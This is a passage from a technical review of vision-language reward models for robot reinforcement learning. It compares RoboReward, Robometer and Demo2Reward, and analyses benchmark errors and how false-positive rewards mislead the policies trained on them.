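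RoboReward 8B came first, ahead of much larger models. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained on robot data for this kind of judgement, came eleventh.

The overall figure gives equal weight to each of the 23 datasets, so RoboArena has 4% of the weight even though it holds 35% of the test examples. Weighting every example equally would give an MAE of about 0.70 for RoboReward 8B and 0.76 for GPT-5 mini, so their order would stay the same.

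Fine-tuning lowered the 8B model's error by only 0.08 on RoboArena, the better guide to real failures, compared with 0.23 on the Open X-Embodiment datasets. The same process produced the made-up failures in both the training and test sets, so part of the larger gain may come from the model learning what made-up failures look like.

GPT-5 mini's second place is also hard to interpret because it planned and checked the made-up failures, so the labels may be biased towards its outputs. On RoboArena, where human evaluators had assigned the original scores, it did slightly worse than Qwen3-VL 8B did without fine-tuning.

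Accuracy also varied widely between datasets. RoboReward 8B had an MAE of 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place recordings and 1.39 on recordings of two arms handling a towel. On a set of household tasks such as making coffee, fine-tuning raised the 8B model's error from 0.70 to 1.20.

MAE doesn't distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones. Suppose a robot makes ten attempts, nine of which deserve a 1 and one a 5. One judge gives a 5 to one of the failures and scores everything else correctly. A second judge gives a 2 to four of the failures and scores the rest correctly. Both have an MAE of 0.4, but the first rewards a failure as much as the success, while the second still scores the success far above every failure.

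### Newer scores

RoboReward 8B no longer has the lowest reported error. *FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, 2026) reports an MAE of 0.400 for Flora-Rewarder, a judge built at NVIDIA by fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Among general models, GPT-6 Astra had an MAE of 0.554, Kimi K3 0.682 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 0.833. Leng and colleagues attribute Flora-Rewarder's advantage over Astra to partly completed tasks. In one example, a robot toppled a bottle but failed to knock it off the table. Flora-Rewarder gave the correct score of 3, while Astra gave a 1.

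A model that judges whole attempts well can still miss the moment when something goes wrong. Leng and colleagues also tested models on 40 recordings of two-armed robots in which people had labelled every half-second as normal, suboptimal or a failure. Astra identified none of the failure moments as failures, although it noticed bad actions in general almost as well as Flora-Rewarder. Flora-Rewarder identified 53% of the failure moments but also labelled about 11% of the normal ones as failures.

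Leng and colleagues took RoboReward's error of 0.665 from the original paper, but other researchers have measured higher errors. *Robo2Process* (2026) reports an MAE of 0.996 for the 8B model on the RoboArena examples, where the original paper reported 0.768. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.11 on the benchmark. The differences may come from different prompts, video frames or ways of averaging. They are larger than the gaps between most neighbouring models in the ranking, so a small lead on this benchmark is weak evidence that one model is better unless the same group tested both in the same way.

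Kwok and colleagues reduced their figure from 1.11 to 0.72 without retraining the judge. A VLM assigns a probability to every possible score, and the judge normally returns the most likely one. They instead averaged the scores, weighted by probability, and repeated the evaluation eight times. If a judge gives a 60% chance to a score of 5 and a 40% chance to a score of 1, the usual method returns 5 and theirs returns 3.4. A policy that exploits an uncertain verdict would then receive a lower reward.

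### What the made-up failures contributed

To find out whether the made-up failures were useful, Lee and colleagues trained the 4B model on different parts of the data.

| Training data | All datasets | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any made-up failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training without made-up failures raised the error from 0.845 to 1.450, which is worse than the same model's 1.032 before any fine-tuning. In that training data, every recording from Open X-Embodiment had a score of 5, and all the lower scores came from RoboArena's robot platform. The model could therefore do well in training by recognising the platform and giving most other robots a 5. Adding successes to the training data can make a judge worse if matching failures are missing.

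Training on the made-up failures barely changed results on RoboArena, apparently because the real failures in the training data were enough for that platform. The benchmark can't show how much made-up failures help a judge recognise real failures on other robots, because its failures on those robots are also made up. Some evidence comes from Lee and colleagues' own robot trials and from FailBench, in which Navasardyan and colleagues later tested RoboReward on outside data.

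### Steering a policy through its noise

Lee and colleagues used DSRL (diffusion steering via reinforcement learning) for all their RL experiments. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*. A diffusion policy starts with a list of random numbers, called noise, and refines it in several steps until it becomes an action. If the refining steps add no randomness, the same scene and noise always produce the same action, so one can choose the action by choosing the noise.

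DSRL works as follows:

1. Researchers train a diffusion policy on demonstrations and freeze it.
2. A much smaller policy looks at the scene and chooses the noise.
3. The frozen policy turns the noise into an action, and the robot carries it out.
4. RL uses the reward to update the small policy.

This makes learning fast enough for a real robot. In one of Wagenmaker and colleagues' tests, an arm put a cube in a bowl in 2 of 10 trials before training and in 9 of 10 after about 40 practice attempts. An earlier RL method never succeeded. But DSRL needs a starting policy that sometimes does the task, because it can only select from what the frozen policy can produce.

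That restriction probably also makes reward hacking harder. The frozen policy tends to move the robot the way people did in the demonstrations, so changing its noise is unlikely to produce anything like the odd arm movement that fooled Singh's classifier. A judge that works well with DSRL might be less reliable with an RL method that can change the whole policy.

### Grades or yes-or-no verdicts

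Lee and colleagues chose a five-point scale because of an experiment on three tasks in Robomimic, a robot simulator. They fine-tuned a VLM to predict the simulator's ground truth from video as a yes or no, a progress score between 0 and 1, or a whole number from 1 to 5. They then used each version as the reward for DSRL, with three runs per task.

Policies learned nearly as fast with either kind of progress score as with the ground-truth reward, but did significantly worse with the learned yes-or-no verdicts. The two progress scores worked about equally well, so Lee and colleagues chose whole numbers, which people can assign more consistently.

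The ground-truth reward was itself a yes or no, and it worked best. Yes-or-no rewards can therefore work well, but a judge's mistakes seem to do more harm with them than with graded rewards. A wrong yes gives a failure the full reward, whereas a wrong grade may be off by only one level.

A progress score can also supplement a reward based on the true outcome. Kwok and colleagues used DSRL on a simulated task with a bottle of ketchup and added a VLM's progress score to the simulator's reward at every step. Over five runs, this cut the number of steps needed to reach the same success rate by a factor of about 1.8 and raised the final success rate from 69% to 76%. The policy still had an incentive to finish the task because real success always earned extra reward.

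When the progress score is the only reward, partial credit can favour the wrong policy. On the five-point scale, a policy that always nearly completes the task but never finishes earns 4 per attempt. A policy that succeeds half the time and otherwise achieves nothing averages 3. RL with this score would favour the first policy, while a yes-or-no reward would favour the second.

Lee and colleagues used the same simulator to test whether more accurate judges produce better policies. They took judges from different stages of training, measured their MAE on held-out recordings and trained policies with each. More accurate judges did produce better policies (r = 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). But the judges were all versions of one model, ranging from no fine-tuning to full training, and they all judged the same three tasks. The correlation shows that a well-trained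 judge beats a poorly trained one, and is much weaker evidence that a small lead on a benchmark will produce a better robot. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues challenge the use of accuracy as a guide.

### Trials on a real arm

The real-world test used a WidowX arm and a diffusion policy trained on BridgeData V2. The two tasks were moving a toy monkey onto a towel and opening a drawer. Each training run lasted 6,000 steps, or at least 85 attempts. Lee and colleagues compared three sources of reward: a person who gave 1 for success and 0 for failure, RoboReward 8B, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. Both models scored each attempt from 1 to 5 at its end, without extra training on the two tasks.

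| Source of reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Person | 15 of 20 (75%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| RoboReward 8B | 10 of 20 (50%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |

Twenty trials per task are enough to show that training with RoboReward 8B produced better policies. The starting policy moved the monkey successfully once, and the trained policy did so 10 times. If the two policies were equally good at this task, a gap that large would occur only about 0.3% of the time. The size of the improvement is much less certain, because 10 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 30% to 70%.

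A careful person probably gives better rewards than RoboReward, but these trials can't establish that. Two equally good policies would differ by as much as 10 successes against 15 about 19% of the time, and the gap on the drawer task is even smaller. The person also gave yes-or-no rewards while the judges gave grades, so the rewards differed in more than accuracy.

Lee and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and more trials of the same policies would not show how much the results depend on luck during training. A second run with the same judge might have ended quite differently, as repeated runs did in Verghese and Atkeson's experiments.

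Lee and colleagues point out that the two models rank in the same order on the robot as on the benchmark. With only two models, this would happen half the time by chance. Lee and colleagues did not try GPT-5 mini as a reward. It would have been an interesting third model because its error on the benchmark's recordings of WidowX arms was 0.530, lower than RoboReward 8B's 0.770.

### Mistakes that people would catch

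Lee and colleagues illustrate three mistakes from real attempts, all by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5:

- The gripper came down to the right of the drawer's handle and the drawer stayed closed. The model gave a 5.
- The robot opened the drawer. The model gave a 2.
- The gripper held the monkey above the towel without clearly putting it down. The model gave a 5.

They then asked the model to describe the same videos in detail. It identified the objects correctly but got the decisive events wrong. For the failed drawer attempt, it described the gripper closing around the handle and pulling, although the video showed no clear grasp. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model filled in a typical story instead of following what happened. For the successful attempt, its description ended with the gripper about to grasp the handle. The model also described the monkey being placed on the towel. The descriptions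 came from a separate request, so they may not reveal why the model gave those scores.

A policy that receives a 5 for reaching towards the drawer gets no higher reward for completing the grasp, which may be why the robot improved so little when Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored its attempts.

Lee and colleagues report that RoboReward 8B also makes false judgements of this kind, but they show no examples. *TrustRoboReward* (2026), which presents a competing judge, includes one. The instruction was to put an onion in a big pot, but the robot left the onion on the table and put an egg on the pot. The correct score was 1. RoboReward 4B gave a 4 and RoboReward 8B gave a 5, the same score as Qwen3-VL 8B without fine-tuning. One hand-picked example can't show how common the error is, but RoboReward also rewarded the wrong object in later robot trials.

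## Robometer: learning from comparisons between attempts

RoboReward gives one grade to a whole attempt. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that scores every frame, so a robot gets feedback while it is still working. Training this judge requires a label for every frame, and labeling a million recordings by hand would take too long. Robometer therefore uses a common shortcut, labeling each frame by its time in the recording, and adds comparisons between attempts to cover cases where those labels are wrong.

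### Progress by the clock

A good demonstration starts with nothing done and ends with the task complete. The shortcut is to assume steady progress in between and give frame t of a T-frame recording the label t/T. Frame 30 of 120, for example, is labeled 25% complete.

This formula doesn't give useful labels for failed attempts. If a robot reaches for a cup, knocks it over and stops at frame 120, the formula labels the last frame 100% complete. A person could label the frames instead, but progress in a failed attempt may rise and fall several times, which makes the work slow and the correct labels debatable. Liang and colleagues point out that reward models relying on progress labels have therefore left many failed attempts unused.

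Labeling progress by elapsed time also causes errors in successful demonstrations. Suppose two people each steer a robot to grasp a cup at frame 40 and then need another 40 frames to finish, but one of them pauses for 20 frames after the grasp. The grasp is labeled 0.50 without the pause and 0.40 with it, although the scene is the same. The label also rises by 0.20 during the pause, when the robot makes no progress.

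Corrections are worse, because the label keeps rising while the task goes backwards. *UR-VC* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows a robot smoothing a garment and then losing its grip, which brings the wrinkles back. The paper estimates the real progress at each frame by averaging the time labels of similar-looking frames from other recordings. By this estimate, the task was moving backwards at 13.4% of the frames in 150 recordings of cloth folding, though the true figure is unknown because nobody measured the real progress. The corrected labels still had a correlation of 0.98 with elapsed time, so elapsed time matched the overall trend, but it was wrong when something slipped, which is when a learning robot most needs its progress judged accurately.

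Time labels can fail completely when a task repeats itself. In *Rethink Before You Execute* (2026), a network learned nothing usable from sequences in which the same scenes recurred at different times, because identical images had different labels. Videos of a robot stirring a pot should cause the same problem.

Some papers use more careful labels. *SARM* (2025) divides a task into stages and uses elapsed time to estimate progress only within each stage. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) adds error labels to individual frames in 3,156 recordings, so that a model can learn to lower its progress score when an error occurs. However, someone has to mark the stages and errors.

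### Running a recording backwards

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) produces falling labels without any annotation. It plays a demonstration up to a random frame, then runs it backwards for a random number of frames. If a robot has just picked up a cup, the reversed part looks as though the robot is putting the cup back or dropping it. Each reversed frame keeps its label from the original recording.

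Take a recording of 40 frames. The software plays frames 1 to 24 and then goes back through frames 23 to 12, which makes a clip of 36 frames:

| Place in the clip | Original frame | What the clip seems to show | Label | Label by the clip's own clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | Gripper approaches the cup | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 16 | Gripper closes on the cup | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 24 | 24 | Cup is in the air | 0.60 | 0.60 |
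| 32 | 16 | Cup is back on the table | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 36 | 12 | Gripper is empty, above the cup | 0.30 | 0.90 |

ReWiND's training penalises the squared difference between the score and the label. If the last frame's label is 0.30, a network that had only learned to raise its score with time would score that frame 0.90, for a penalty of 0.36. A network that scored it 0.40 would receive a penalty of only 0.01.

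Zhang, Luo and colleagues also withheld information that the network could have used to count frames. A network of this type normally receives the position of every frame, but theirs received only the position of the first. When they supplied all the positions, the scores followed the order of frames in new demonstrations more closely (a rank correlation of 0.85 instead of 0.79), but the network was worse at ranking failed, nearly successful and successful attempts (0.71 instead of 0.82). Without rewound clips, this second correlation fell further, to 0.56.

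On a real two-armed robot, an hour of RL with ReWiND raised the average success rate on five tasks from 12% to 68%. With an earlier progress model, the rate rose from 8% to 10%. A person watched these attempts and signalled each success, which added a bonus to the reward from ReWiND's score.

Rewound demonstrations don't show some of the ways robots fail. A dropped cup may tip over, roll away or break, but the cup in a reversed recording returns to where it stood. Reversed demonstrations also don't show a gripper missing the cup and closing on empty air beside it. This may be why reversed clips didn't make up for the lack of failed attempts when Schroeder and colleagues trained their judge only on expert recordings.

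### Three training signals

Robometer starts from Qwen3-VL-4B, the open VLM that Lee and colleagues used for the smaller RoboReward. During training, it receives an instruction and two videos, each reduced to eight frames so that the model cannot use length as a clue to quality. It outputs a progress score and a success probability for every frame of the first video, plus a probability that the first video shows the better attempt. Each output has its own loss, the number that training reduces.

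**Progress.** The network divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins and assigns a probability to each. The time label is spread over the two nearest bins. If these are centred on 0.55 and 0.65, for instance, a label of 0.62 becomes 30% for the lower bin and 70% for the upper one. With y for these target shares and p for the network's probabilities, the loss for a frame is

−(y_1 log p_1 + y_2 log p_2 + … + y_10 log p_10).

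When someone uses the judge, the software averages the bin centres, weighted by their probabilities, to get a single score.

The success label is 1 once the task is complete and 0 before that. If s is the predicted probability of success, the loss is −log s for frames labeled 1 and −log(1 − s) for frames labeled 0. Frames labeled 1 are rare, so the software gives them extra weight. It also skips frames just before completion, which even a person might find hard to label.

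The comparison loss is −log q, where q is the probability that the network gives to the better video. The loss is 0.11 when the network gives the right answer a probability of 90%, and 2.30 when it gives the wrong answer that probability.

Training minimises the sum of the three. Doubling the weight of either the progress or the comparison loss gave worse results in simulation.

According to Hugging Face's *ROBOMETER* documentation, which covers a released version of the model, the software returns either the progress score of the last frame or a yes-or-no verdict on success as the reward. The comparisons are never used as a reward themselves. They can improve the progress and success outputs only indirectly, through the layers that these outputs share with the comparison output. To tell which of two attempts is better, the network has to detect details such as whether the cup ended up in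 the gripper, and the progress output can then use those details too.

Christiano and colleagues linked comparisons to rewards more directly, by scoring each clip separately and comparing the totals. Liang and colleagues also tried separate scoring, but it ranked attempts much less accurately. They attribute the difference to having the network process both videos together.

### Three ways to make a pair

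Nobody compared the million recordings by hand. The software builds pairs in which the better video is already known:

| Pair | Better video | Worse video | Progress labels for the worse video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and failed attempt | A success, or the attempt with the higher human score | A poorer attempt at the same task | Usually none |
| Right and wrong task | A video that matches the instruction | A video of another task | 0 for every frame |
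| Forward and rewound | Part of a demonstration | The same part with some or all of it reversed | Labels that fall as the video runs backwards |

The comparison in the first row lets Robometer learn from failures that nobody has scored. A recording of a robot dropping a cup can be used without frame-by-frame labels, as long as it is paired with a successful attempt that ranks higher.

The wrong-task pairs resemble RoboReward's changed instructions, but they never receive partial credit. In half of these pairs, both members come from the same dataset, because otherwise the network could often detect the mismatch by recognising the laboratory in the background.

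Comparisons also make it possible to use recordings in which elapsed time is an unreliable measure of progress. People who steer robots often stop recording some time after the task is done. Liang and colleagues watched ten recordings from each source, marked when the task was complete, and moved the end point accordingly, typically to between 80% and 95% of the recording. In some sources, including one with 108,118 recordings, the delay varied too much for a single correction, so they used those sources only for comparisons.

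### A million recordings, mostly successes

The training set, RBM-1M, has 1,059,370 recordings from 21 robot bodies, as well as videos of people. Each pairing of a video with an instruction counts as one recording, so an attempt filmed by several cameras can be counted more than once.

Failures are still scarce. About 140,000 recordings, or 13% of the total, come from sources that mix successes with failures. Nearly three-quarters of those recordings come from simulators, which leaves about 38,000 from real robots, including some successes. The set also includes RoboReward's training examples, with their made-up failures.

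To test the judge, Liang and colleagues recorded several hundred new attempts at three universities, in scenes absent from the training data. They measured how well its final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, using Kendall's tau. This is the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked incorrectly, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

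| Training | Correlation with time in successful attempts | Kendall's tau | Average gap between successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Without ties, a tau of 0.31 would mean that the judge ranked about 66% of pairs correctly, and 0.64 would mean 82%. The order of the three versions was the same on all six sets of test recordings, so the improvement is unlikely to come from a single scene.

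The second row is more surprising because this version learned from no failed attempts, yet rewound clips and mismatched instructions raised tau by 0.23. When Liang and colleagues removed one kind of pair at a time from the full system, tau fell the most, to 0.48, without the rewound clips. Adding real and simulated failures raised tau by another 0.10. Tian and colleagues likewise found that even a modest amount of real bad behaviour in the training data reduced false positives.

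The figures in the first column hardly change. They come from a test that many papers rely on, but it measures only whether scores rise during a successful attempt, so a score that simply tracked elapsed time would pass perfectly. When trained with progress labels alone, the judge scored 0.93 on this test but barely separated successes from failures, whose final scores differed by 0.08 on average.

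Better data and the new training method both contributed to Robometer's lead over RoboReward. On the same recordings, RoboReward 4B had a tau of 0.50, while Robometer reached 0.55 when trained only on RoboReward's data and 0.64 with the full set. RoboReward 8B was clearly more accurate than the 4B model at assigning grades from 1 to 5 on Lee and colleagues' benchmark, but it was slightly worse at putting attempts in order, with a tau of 0.47.

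Judges of this kind still base their scores partly on elapsed time. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges, including Robometer, on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to choose between them, but frame-by-frame scores tracked how long an attempt had been running more closely than the state of the task. *SARM2* (2026) shows examples in which a version of Robometer with extra training missed moments when a robot was struggling to fold a pair of shorts. The developers of a competing judge chose these examples.

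### Trials on a real arm

Liang and colleagues first tested in simulation whether better rankings lead to better policies, by training policies from scratch to close a drawer and a microwave. The policies learned faster with rewards from the judge trained with comparisons and failures than from the versions without them, and two to four times faster than with a reward given only for true success.

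Robometer was then used on a Franka arm, with no extra training for the tasks. The starting policy was π0, a large pretrained robot model, and DSRL steered it by choosing its noise, as in the RoboReward trials. In the one-stage task, the robot had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. In the two-stage task, it had to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on. Each run lasted 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes, and each figure comes from 20 trials.

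| Task | Starting policy | Trained with RoboReward 4B | Trained with Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl onto table | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Corn into pot, then lid | 20% | 20% | 70% |

The gap on the two-stage task is unlikely to be due to chance. On the bowl task, two equally good policies would show a gap at least as large as 17 successes to 11 about 8% of the time. Liang and colleagues chose the 4B version of RoboReward because it had done best in their own tests, so this comparison doesn't include the 8B version that Lee and colleagues used on their robot.

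A person's only role was to reset the scene. When the judge classified an attempt as successful, the attempt ended. In the two-stage task, the judge's output also triggered the robot's switch from the corn to the lid.

Liang and colleagues trace RoboReward's poorer results to this role. The table around the dish rack was cluttered, and RoboReward often gave the top grade when the robot picked up something other than the bowl. During training on the bowl task, it classified 51 attempts as successes, 45 of them wrongly. Robometer classified 18 as successes, all correctly. On the two-stage task, the starting policy tended to drop the corn near the pot. RoboReward often graded this as a success too, so the robot moved on to the lid, and the trained policy kept dropping corn into various parts of the dish rack.

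The reward formula made such mistakes damaging. At each step of the bowl task, the robot lost 1 point and gained the judge's score, a number between 0 and 1. This penalty stopped only when the judge reported success. Suppose the score averages 0.5, so that the robot loses half a point per step. An attempt that runs to the limit of 240 steps then totals −120, and one that puts the bowl on the table after 120 steps totals −60. An attempt in which the robot grabs the wrong object after 60 steps and the judge falsely reports success totals −30. The penalty was meant to make the robot finish quickly, much like the one Verghese and Atkeson added, but it also rewards the robot for getting a false success as early as possible.

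One likely reason Robometer avoided the mistake is that its training included many videos of the wrong task being done competently, all labelled as zero progress. RoboReward was built to grade finished attempts but was also used to judge attempts still under way, which gave it many more chances to report a false success. Robometer has a separate output for judging attempts under way.

The zero false positives come from one training run on one task, and the policy in that run may have done fewer things that could mislead Robometer. *CRITICHACK* later found wrong-object errors in Robometer too.

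### Catching failures

Robometer can also monitor a robot that is not being trained. The software reports a failure if the progress score has been falling over the last few frames. Liang and colleagues tested this on 100 recordings, 70 of them failures, across seven tasks. They compared the judges by F1, which combines the share of reported failures that are real with the share of real failures that the judge reports. Robometer averaged 0.81 and RoboReward 4B averaged 0.74.

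Like overall accuracy, F1 can be high even for a useless detector. One that labeled all 100 recordings as failures would score about 0.82. Robometer caught 77% of the failures and correctly passed 70% of the successes, compared with 69% and 63% for RoboReward. That gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.74 for Robometer and 0.66 for RoboReward. Robometer did worst on folding a towel, where it caught only 54% of failures.

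No judge of this design can detect every failure. Liang and colleagues note that a camera does not show how firmly a gripper holds an object, and that eight frames may leave out a brief but decisive event in a long task. The progress score also depends on how the instruction is worded. When a robot made coffee, the score stalled under a short instruction but rose steadily when the instruction spelled out the steps.

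### Learning from the robot's own results

In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a *value function*, a network that estimates how well an attempt is likely to go from the current moment on. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. Every step subtracts 1 point, and failure subtracts a large extra penalty at the end. In a successful attempt, the target for each frame is minus the number of steps remaining, divided by the length of the longest attempt at that task. If that length is 600 steps, a frame 150 steps before success has a target of −0.25. Frames from failed attempts have targets near the bottom of the scale.

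Within a single successful attempt, the value function's labels still follow elapsed time, so a pause counts as progress. But failed attempts are labeled too. If robots that hold a shirt by the wrong corner usually fail, the value of that scene drops, even though nobody has marked the corner as a mistake. Robometer learns about failure from other people's robots and can judge a new task without new labels, whereas the value function learns how one robot fails at one task and needs people to label that robot's attempts.

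The policy learns from recorded actions sorted using the value function. Actions that raised the value by more than a set threshold are tagged "positive" and the rest "negative", and the policy learns from both. On the real task, the software always requests positive actions. After each round of practice, the researchers retrain the value function on everything collected so far, including the new human labels. If the policy found a way to inflate the value of a bad scene, the resulting failures would therefore correct the value function in the next round. VICE has a similar correction, but it also counts the robot's successes as failures.

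With this method, robots more than doubled the number of times per hour they successfully folded varied laundry and made espresso, and they failed about half as often. Those gains also reflect corrections by people who took over the controls during practice. In a narrower test without such corrections, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often got it wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time.

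## Demo2Reward: using demonstrations to rewrite the judge's instructions

RoboReward and Robometer both retrain an open VLM on thousands of recordings. Demo2Reward, by Gumbsch and colleagues, changes only the written instruction that accompanies the video, not the VLM's weights. It needs three to ten demonstrations of the task.

The case for Demo2Reward begins with an experiment in which a simulated arm had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. At every time step, the VLM Qwen3-VL-8B received the video so far and output 1 if it classified the task as complete and 0 if not. These outputs were the only reward for the policy controlling the arm. In five training runs, the policy collected more and more reward but never put the nut on the peg.

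The judge reported success too early, sometimes while the robot was still picking up the nut. In three demonstrations, it passed 5.3% of the clips showing an unfinished task but only 0.6% of those showing a finished one, so an unfinished scene was about nine times as likely to be rewarded. A policy that learned to stay in the scenes the judge wrongly passed could receive far more reward than one that finished the task.

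Gumbsch and colleagues asked for a verdict at every step to make the effect easy to see. In their other experiments, the judge gives one verdict at the end of each attempt, which takes much less compute and gives the policy fewer chances to collect false rewards.

### Searching for a better instruction

A person first labels every frame of the demonstrations as finished or unfinished. The search then works as follows:

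1. The software cuts each demonstration into clips that start at the beginning and end at every possible time step. Three demonstrations of 100 steps give 300 clips. A clip counts as a success if the task is complete in its last frame.
2. A second VLM reads the current instruction, the judge's error rates, one labelled demonstration and five clips that the judge got wrong. It then writes a new instruction.
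3. The judge grades all the clips again with the new instruction.
4. The software keeps the new instruction if it scores better than the old one, and the loop repeats, 100 times in all.

RoboReward's developers also cut successful videos short, but they used the clips to train the judge's weights.

The score for an instruction is

TNR + 0.01 × TPR.

The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of finished clips that it accepts. The search weights TNR 100 times as heavily as TPR, so it removes false positives first and only then tries to recover missed successes.

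In one task, a simulated arm had to put a can into the right one of four compartments. The original instruction described the scene and the goal. Under the rewritten instruction, the judge should accept the final frame only if the can sits stably in a compartment and the gripper has let go and stopped moving. The table compares both instructions with one that makes the judge reject everything.

| Instruction | Finished clips recognised | Unfinished clips passed | Search score | Balanced accuracy |
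|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 26.1% | 0.749 | 0.87 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 0% | 1.000 | 0.50 |
| Rewritten | 68.8% | 0% | 1.007 | 0.84 |

Balanced accuracy would have favoured the original instruction, although the rewritten one trained a better policy.

The middle row shows the weakness of this score. An instruction under which the judge never gives a reward is useless for training, yet it scores far above the original and only 0.007 below the best one found. It is also hard to improve on in small steps. A new instruction that led the judge to recognise half the successes would gain 0.005, but with 300 unfinished clips, two false positives would more than cancel that gain, though one would not. Gumbsch and colleagues report that a search rarely recovers once it has found such an instruction. They therefore run ten separate searches, using two sizes of VLM to write the instructions,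 and keep the best result. Each search takes between one and a half and four hours, and all ten can run at once.

### Why the stricter judge trains a better policy

With the original instruction, the judge tended to report success as soon as the robot had picked up the can. If it passes every attempt that ends with the can in the gripper, a policy that picks up the can and stops gets a reward of 1 per attempt, the same as a policy that puts it in the container. Picking up the can is easier, so RL will probably find that behaviour first, and learning to put the can in the container would not increase the reward.

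With the rewritten instruction, a policy gets no reward for stopping early. If the judge recognises 69% of successes regardless of how they look, a policy that always succeeds averages 0.69 and one that succeeds half the time averages 0.34. Rewards are less frequent and lower on average, but the policy can increase them only by succeeding more often.

The difference is largest when successes are rare. If 5% of attempts succeeded and the judge made errors at the same rates as on the clips, 83% of its rewards would go to failed attempts under the original instruction, and none would under the rewritten one.

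The missed successes may also matter less in training than the 31% suggests. Many of the finished clips end just after the can lands, when the gripper may still be touching it or moving away. In training, the judge receives the end of a full-length attempt, when the robot has usually had time to let go.

The can task involves a clear trade between the two kinds of error, but others do not:

| Task | Finished clips recognised, before and after | Unfinished clips passed, before and after |
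|---|---|---|
| Can into container | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% |
| Square nut onto peg | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% |
| Round nut onto peg | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% |
| Pull box with stick | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% |

On the round-nut task, the search reduced both false positives and missed successes. On the stick task, the original instruction produced no false positives, so the whole improvement came from recognising more successes. Better policies on these two tasks are therefore evidence that better instructions help in general, but not that it is worth missing some successes to avoid false positives. The can and square-nut tasks test that trade-off, and on both, the rewritten instruction led to a better policy, averaged over five training runs.

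### Do false positives do more harm?

In 2024, Huang and colleagues ran a controlled test in Montezuma's Revenge, where they could read the player's position and so set the errors exactly. All the agents in this table received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, and the researchers then added rewards for following a written walkthrough. Learning speed is the area under the curve of total reward, so higher is better.

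| Added reward | Agents that reached the goal | Learning speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.550 |
| Correct rewards for each step, in order | 100% | 0.608 |
| Small rewards for merely getting near a target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Rewards for steps done out of order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

The agents with no added reward all reached the goal, because the novelty bonus was enough to solve this task by itself. They were in the same position as agents whose judge missed every success, but a robot that depends entirely on its judge would learn nothing from such a judge. Agents did worse with false positives than with no judge. When the steps were rewarded in any order, agents kept collecting the reward for walking to the exit door without having fetched the key.

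Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that treats the judge's reward as an estimate of how much an agent can still earn from its current state. If the estimate is never too high, they can prove a limit on how much its errors distort what the agent learns. A single overestimate removes that guarantee, because the agent may seek out the overrated state and find more overrated states from there. The argument compares worst cases, so it doesn't prove that false positives do more harm than false negatives in every task.

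*RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) divides a task into steps and uses a VLM to check whether the current step is complete. If the VLM accepts the step, the robot receives a bonus and starts earning rewards for the next one. In simulated tasks, the researchers replaced the VLM's errors with artificial ones at chosen rates. Policies succeeded 94.0% of the time with no errors, 21.8% when the check wrongly accepted 30% of incomplete steps, and 66.0% when it wrongly rejected 30% of complete steps.

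Much of this gap comes from repeated checking. If each check has an independent 30% chance of error, the system will miss a completed step five times in a row only 0.2% of the time, but it will wrongly accept an incomplete step at least once in five checks 83% of the time. The next check can correct a missed success, whereas a false acceptance moves the robot on to a step it isn't ready for. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with real VLM verdicts. On one group of tasks, policies succeeded 31.4% of the time when the system checked every 128 steps and 12.7% when it checked every 16. On another group, an intermediate interval worked best.

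*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* also found that missed successes did only moderate harm, but warns that this may be too optimistic because real errors are rarely independent. A real detector that misses a success in one frame will probably miss it in the next few, and the robot may then be stuck on a finished command for a long time.

### When missed successes could be worse

False positives do the most damage when a policy can find and repeat them, and when the judge still rewards enough real successes. If either condition doesn't hold, missed successes could be the bigger problem.

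A judge can be so strict that the robot almost never receives a reward. On the square-nut task, the judge recognised only 6.7% of clips showing the finished task when it used the rewritten instruction. If that rate applied to whole attempts and the policy succeeded 1% of the time, it would receive about one reward in every 1,500 attempts. That many attempts is practical in simulation but usually not on a real robot. In the experiment, the policy began by imitating demonstrations, so it presumably succeeded far more often.

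Missed successes also do more harm when they follow a pattern. If a judge rejects every cup placed with its handle to the left, and the robot can only place cups that way, the policy gets no reward for doing the task correctly. If the same judge also accepted just a few failures at random, those false positives would do less harm than its missed successes.

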